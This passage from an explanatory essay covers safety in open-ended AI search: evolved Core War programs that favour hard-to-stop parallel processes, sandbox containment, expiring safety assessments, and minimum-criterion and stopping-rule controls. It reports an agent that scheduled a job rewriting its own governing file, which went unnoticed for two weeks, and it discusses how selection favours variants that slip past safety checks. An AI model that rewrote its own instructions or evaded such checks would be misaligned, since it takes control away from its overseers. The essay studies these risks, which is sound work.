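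The search begins with one warrior. MAP-Elites then looks for a second warrior that beats it, using GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify the programs. The winner joins the list of opponents, and in each later round the software looks for a warrior that can beat all the previous winners together.

A warrior raises its score both by surviving and by eliminating others. A battle between N warriors has N points, spread evenly over its length, and the warriors still running at each moment split that moment's points. In a battle between two, a warrior that crashes its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 points and the opponent gets 0.5.

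Kumar and colleagues first ran searches against 294 human-written warriors, with one fixed opponent in each search. For 96.3 per cent of the human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior won or drew. But the average evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9 per cent of them, because it had specialised in its own opponent.

As they faced a growing list of opponents over successive rounds, the warriors became better all-rounders, as measured against 317 human-written warriors, a kind of held-out test. Across 96 independent runs, the warriors' behaviour also became more alike, although their code did not. This convergence was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs, but it suggests that developers who inspect only code could miss the same behaviour arising in different programs.

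The warriors that did best tended to start many parallel processes, since an opponent has to stop every one of them. Kumar and colleagues treat this pattern as a rough guide, because they averaged scores from battles against different opponents. But it is what one would expect from selection for persistence, since the score favoured warriors that were hard to shut down even though nobody had asked for them.

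The experiment was safer than Tierra because central software did all the copying between rounds. A warrior could copy itself within a battle, but this left descendants only if it also helped the warrior score well. Each battle started afresh, and the warriors' language ran only on the simulated machine. The researchers say the code cannot run outside it, but this, like Ray's claim about Tierra, assumes the simulator has no exploitable flaw. The pressure to change also weakened over time, as each new opponent made up a smaller share of the list.

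The method's most useful applications would lose some of this protection. Kumar and colleagues suggest using the method to discover real cybersecurity exploits and defences. The output would then be code that runs on ordinary computers, and a sandbox would have to contain it without the added protection of an artificial language.

### Why yesterday's safety test expires

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether people can control the creativity of open-ended systems productively and predictably. Sheth and colleagues argue that the difficulty of control follows from the definition of open-endedness. They call a system open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer. The products are novel if an observer who stops learning today will always find some later ones harder to predict. Learnability means that observers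 predict better when they have seen more of the system's history.

Safety then depends on when somebody assesses it. Let R(A) be the harm that an observer, using only what is known today, expects from product A, and let ε be the highest acceptable risk. An assessment fails to cover the future when:

**R(next product) ≤ ε, but R(later product) > ε**

A developer could correctly approve the next product and still have no grounds for approving the search that will produce the later one.

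This is a good argument against one-off certification, but it doesn't show that open-ended systems will cause harm. A program that endlessly invents chess puzzles might keep surprising people without harming anyone. Sheth and colleagues also claim that any open-ended system faces an unavoidable trade-off between safety, speed and novelty. That is plausible for a system that designs chemicals, but less so for one that designs game levels. The researchers accept that the right balance depends on the application.

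The real cases come from agents with some open-ended features, since fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed. In one report, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file governing its own behaviour. People noticed the change only two weeks later.

Researchers who favour open-ended AI accept much of this. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building, and argues that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together.

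### Minimum criteria and stopping rules

People can control a search without a fixed goal by setting a minimum criterion that every variant must meet before it reproduces and a rule for when the search stops. Minimal criterion coevolution can produce increasingly complex results under such a criterion. Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety constraints into this criterion and limiting how far a new product may depart from known safe ones or how complex it may become.

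The advantage of a criterion over a score is that a variant gets no extra copies for passing by a wider margin, so selection doesn't favour ever more convincing displays of safety. But selection still favours whatever gets a variant past the check, as it did in Ofria's experiments. Suppose a search makes 1,000 new variants per generation, 1 per cent are unsafe, and the check misses one unsafe variant in ten. On average, one unsafe variant then passes per generation. In novelty search, that variant may leave many offspring because it does something new.

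The criterion must also apply to behaviour that nobody has foreseen. It is easy to check whether a program has solved a maze, but much harder to check whether an unfamiliar plan is harmless. Developers can avoid part of this difficulty by setting limits that don't depend on understanding the plan, such as a cap on processor time or a ban on network connections. These restrict what a variant can do but cannot ensure that its output is safe to use.

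A stopping rule limits how long the search has to find something dangerous. In the earlier example of a sandbox flaw that one variant in a million exploits, stopping after 100,000 variants instead of a million would cut the chance of finding the flaw from 63 to about 10 per cent. The risk per variant may rise as the search reaches less familiar kinds of variants. But stopping early can also mean missing useful results. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch, a system that searches for new algorithms, needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins.

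Open-ended search first weakens the human-set score, because it replaces a fixed goal with a changing one. It then weakens held-out tests, since developers have to write tests for behaviour that doesn't exist yet. Episodes also become less closed. In novelty search, the archive lets earlier runs affect later scores even if every variant starts with an empty memory. Replication limits and sandboxes can stay intact, as they did in Digital Red Queen, if the developer keeps central control of copying and doesn't need to release what the search produces.

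Competition makes a stopping rule harder to keep, because a developer that stops early may lose to one that continues. Anthropic's recent plans give some idea of how much longer a developer might wait if its competitors had to wait too. According to Tech Trenches, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable, but it wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.
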